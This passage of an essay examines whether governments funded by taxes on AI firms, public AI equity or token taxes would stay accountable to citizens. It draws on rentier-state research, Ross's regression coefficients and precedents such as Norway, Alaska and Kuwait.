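Many countries would struggle to collect such a tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign multinational. The firm charges local businesses a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits, and books its own profit abroad. In the model, about 13 percent of the country's output leaves this way every period. Corporate tax reaches almost none of this money, but a 10 percent levy on digital services reaches it wherever the servers are. A robot tax is easy to administer but misses the AI profits.

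The comparison with rentier states therefore fits only some countries. A country that is home to the leading AI firms might collect a lot of revenue from them, but one that only buys AI could lose its wage taxes and get no windfall. Its government would still need money from its citizens, who would have less to give. The closest precedents are the fiscal crises in Africa around 1990, which weakened autocrats who could no longer pay their supporters. Those crises are no evidence that a democracy would be safe in the same position.

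In the AI firms' home country, the government would still depend on taxpayers, but they would be a handful of companies. Studies of rich taxpayers suggest that taxation might then lead to representation for those companies. Planters in the American South accepted higher taxes when they controlled how the state spent the money, and legislatures that reassured the wealthy helped autocracies collect income tax. Timmons found that governments tend to protect the property of those who pay. AI firms that supplied half the budget would have a lot of bargaining power because, unlike oil companies, which can't move their oil fields, they could threaten to move their profits or operations elsewhere.

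How a government spends its revenue from AI would be one sign of whom it serves. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a tax on AI reduces income inequality in the short run if the government pays out the revenue as a universal basic income. The tax reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidizes labor, and increases it if the revenue subsidizes AI.

### A tax or a windfall?

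The existing regressions' predictions for such a government depend on whether a tax on AI firms counts as a tax. Ross's data would count it as one, like any other corporate tax. Prichard and colleagues' dataset doesn't count taxes on oil companies as taxes, because ordinary citizens don't pay them. AI is not a natural resource, so the dataset's present rules would still count AI taxes as taxes, but the same reasoning could apply to them. The invented budgets below show how much this classification matters.

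| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on citizens and ordinary firms | 90 | 40 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 0 | 50 |
| Borrowing | 10 | 10 |
| Spending | 100 | 100 |
| Tax/Spend if AI taxes count as taxes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tax/Spend if AI taxes count as a windfall | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If AI taxes count as taxes, nothing has changed and Ross's model predicts no effect on democracy. If they count as a windfall, Tax/Spend has fallen by 0.5. Ross's five-year coefficient of 1.020 then gives

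0.5 × 1.020 ≈ 0.5 points

off the ten-point regime score after five years. If the new budget lasts, the loss approaches

0.51 / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 1.4 points

in the long run. For a full democracy, that is a fall from 10 to 8.6. On the original Polity scale it would go from +10 to about +7, and researchers usually count a country as a democracy if it scores at least +6. So even if we take the coefficient at face value and choose the less favorable coding, the average country in this position would be a damaged democracy rather than a dictatorship.

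This illustrates what the coefficient means and is not a forecast. The coefficient comes largely from differences between countries, so it may not describe what happens when one country changes. A fall of 0.5 is more than two standard deviations, and few if any rich democracies have gone through one. A government might also keep listening to taxpayers until they supply very little of its money and then stop, which a straight line can't capture. For a similar fall in tax reliance, Prichard and colleagues' methods give estimates ranging from almost no change to a loss of more than half the scale.

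The United States doesn't fit the starting point either. The federal government borrowed about a quarter of what it spent in 2025, so its Tax/Spend was already near 0.75. If AI profits covered the deficit, Tax/Spend would rise under Ross's coding, and the model would predict a more democratic country.

Deciding how to code the revenue would also get harder over time. A statistician can pick out an oil company, and a data center operator with few employees is similar enough to treat the same way. But a hospital chain that uses AI for most of its work still has patients who will pay higher prices if its taxes go up. Once most firms run on AI, there may be no separate category of AI revenue to reclassify.

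### A public share in AI

A government could instead own part of the AI industry. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would create public ownership in generative AI firms. Korinek and Lockwood also assess sovereign wealth funds and windfall clauses, in which firms commit in advance to share extraordinary profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses public investment funds in Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi to show that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into lasting public wealth. It recommends establishing the public's claim before private owners are entrenched.

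Dividends from a state's shares are non-tax revenue in any dataset, so the findings on windfalls apply directly. Those findings are least worrying for public services, because Indonesian districts spent a permanent grant well and a large fund can similarly pay out a steady amount every year. They are more worrying for political competition. Argentine provinces with large federal transfers had less competitive elections, apparently because so many people depended on the governor for their living.

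The three model funds also belong to very different governments. Norway's is accountable to an elected parliament and Abu Dhabi's to a ruling family, so a fund makes money available without determining who controls it.

The design of the fund might affect how closely citizens watch it. In the Kampala games, a personal share of the oil money raised people's demands, but a claim shared by all Ugandans did not. This suggests that an account in each citizen's name would raise demands more than a national fund of the same value. However, the effect appeared in a game where punishing a leader cost little.

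Alaska has tried something close to this. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. Alaskans defended money they had never paid in, but they were protecting their own dividends, which is narrower than holding a government to account for the rest of its spending. The US Constitution also protects Alaska's elections, so they don't depend on the state's tax system.

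### Consumption taxes paid out of transfers

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to raise a larger share of revenue while people are still the main consumers. Irwin and colleagues' token tax is a consumption tax that would add a percentage to what people pay for AI services, which providers often price by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that bills $1 would pay the government 10 cents. Businesses that use AI to make other products would not pay the tax. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI firms could benefit too.

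Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass this tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would not restore that incentive. They argue that a state that gets most of its money from AI has less reason to care about its people, and a successful token tax would also raise money from AI. Whether the tax also links the government to its citizens depends on where the token buyers get their income.

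If they get it from the government, the link is mostly an accounting entry. Suppose a state receives 80 from AI firms and gives its citizens transfers, which they spend entirely on taxed goods. Here are three ways to arrange it:

| AI revenue | Transfers | Consumption tax | What citizens can buy | Consumption tax as a share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
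| 80 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 0.5 |

In each case, citizens get the same goods and the state has the same outside income. Yet by Ross's coefficient, the last country should score half a point higher on democracy than the first after five years. A ruler facing a tax revolt in that country could cut the transfers. Citizens would then have nothing to withhold, so the argument fails at the step where the ruler needs their money, even though half the budget appears to come from taxpayers. *The AI curse* (2026), a Korea Times column, similarly argues that living on stipends could leave people able to consume but with little standing as citizens.

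Taxation might still lead citizens to demand more from a government funded by AI, even if their income came from that government. In the Blora and Kampala experiments, researchers taxed money they had handed out themselves, and people still became more interested in the budget or more willing to punish a leader. Someone who loses a fifth of a government transfer to tax at the till could be just as annoyed. But in Hoem Sjursen's experiment, taxation had an effect only when people had earned the money. No one has tested a tax on a permanent stipend, though it would be easy to do in a laboratory.

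A token tax also requires little cooperation from the public. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing companies to count the tokens and report the tax to the government. If the count fails, the cloud company would apply a rate based on average token use or, as a last resort, inspect the AI model from inside. People could refuse to pay only by giving up AI, so the government would gain little from making concessions to them. The ruler with an efficient tax office is in the same position in the small model of the ruler's choice.

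Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems themselves use a growing share of resources and taxing human consumption no longer raises enough. They treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. This revenue would be a pure windfall, because it would come from neither citizens' work nor their purchases.

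### How well the evidence transfers

Most of the evidence comes from autocracies and poor countries, so it probably overstates the danger for an established democracy. Windfalls help rulers who do not hold elections resist demands for them, but it is harder to take elections away from people who already have them. Savoia and colleagues also found that part of the correlation between taxation and democracy comes from democracy's effect on taxation, so the correlation overstates the risk.

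But the experiments in poor countries involved tiny taxes, such as Kananga's $2 a year, while a worker in a rich country may pay a third of their income in tax. If the size of the tax matters, ending taxes in rich countries could change people's behavior more than these experiments suggest.

Norway is the usual reason for optimism about AI-funded governments. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

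A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essays objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. Norway is also a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because Norwegians still pay high income taxes and a 25 percent value-added tax, and the government aims to spend only about 3 percent of its oil fund each year. Its example shows that a democracy can receive a huge windfall and keep its institutions while it continues to tax its citizens, but not what happens when the taxing stops.

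Kuwait is closer to that case. It has no personal income tax, and it has had an elected assembly since 1963, so representation can exist for decades without taxation. But its rulers have repeatedly shut the assembly down, most recently in May 2024.

Every government that researchers have studied has needed the work of a substantial share of its people, so the evidence is too optimistic about governments funded by AI. The Gulf states come closest to an exception, because foreigners do most of the private-sector work and citizens can be a small minority of the population. Their rulers have mostly given citizens public jobs and generous services but little power. These rulers still need the foreign workers, and they need loyal citizens in the army and the ministries. An AI-funded government might need neither, in which case its citizens would lose their leverage as workers, soldiers and taxpayers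 at the same time. The regressions can't show whether these losses would add up or make each other worse.

Oil revenue is also unstable and eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and their workers. Drago and Laine argue that AI income would not run out, so rulers would lose this reason. Citizens' loss of leverage would then last longer. But steady income is better for public services, as in Indonesia, so citizens of an AI-funded state could be well provided for and still have little say in government.

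*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have AI to help. That is a reasonable hope for revenue, since a finance ministry would see wage taxes falling each year while voters could still choose what replaced them. The political effects would be harder to notice. If they build up slowly, as Ross's estimates suggest and Prichard and colleagues believe, a country could replace most of its taxes and see almost no change in its democracy scores for several years, by which time its new sources of revenue would have powerful defenders.
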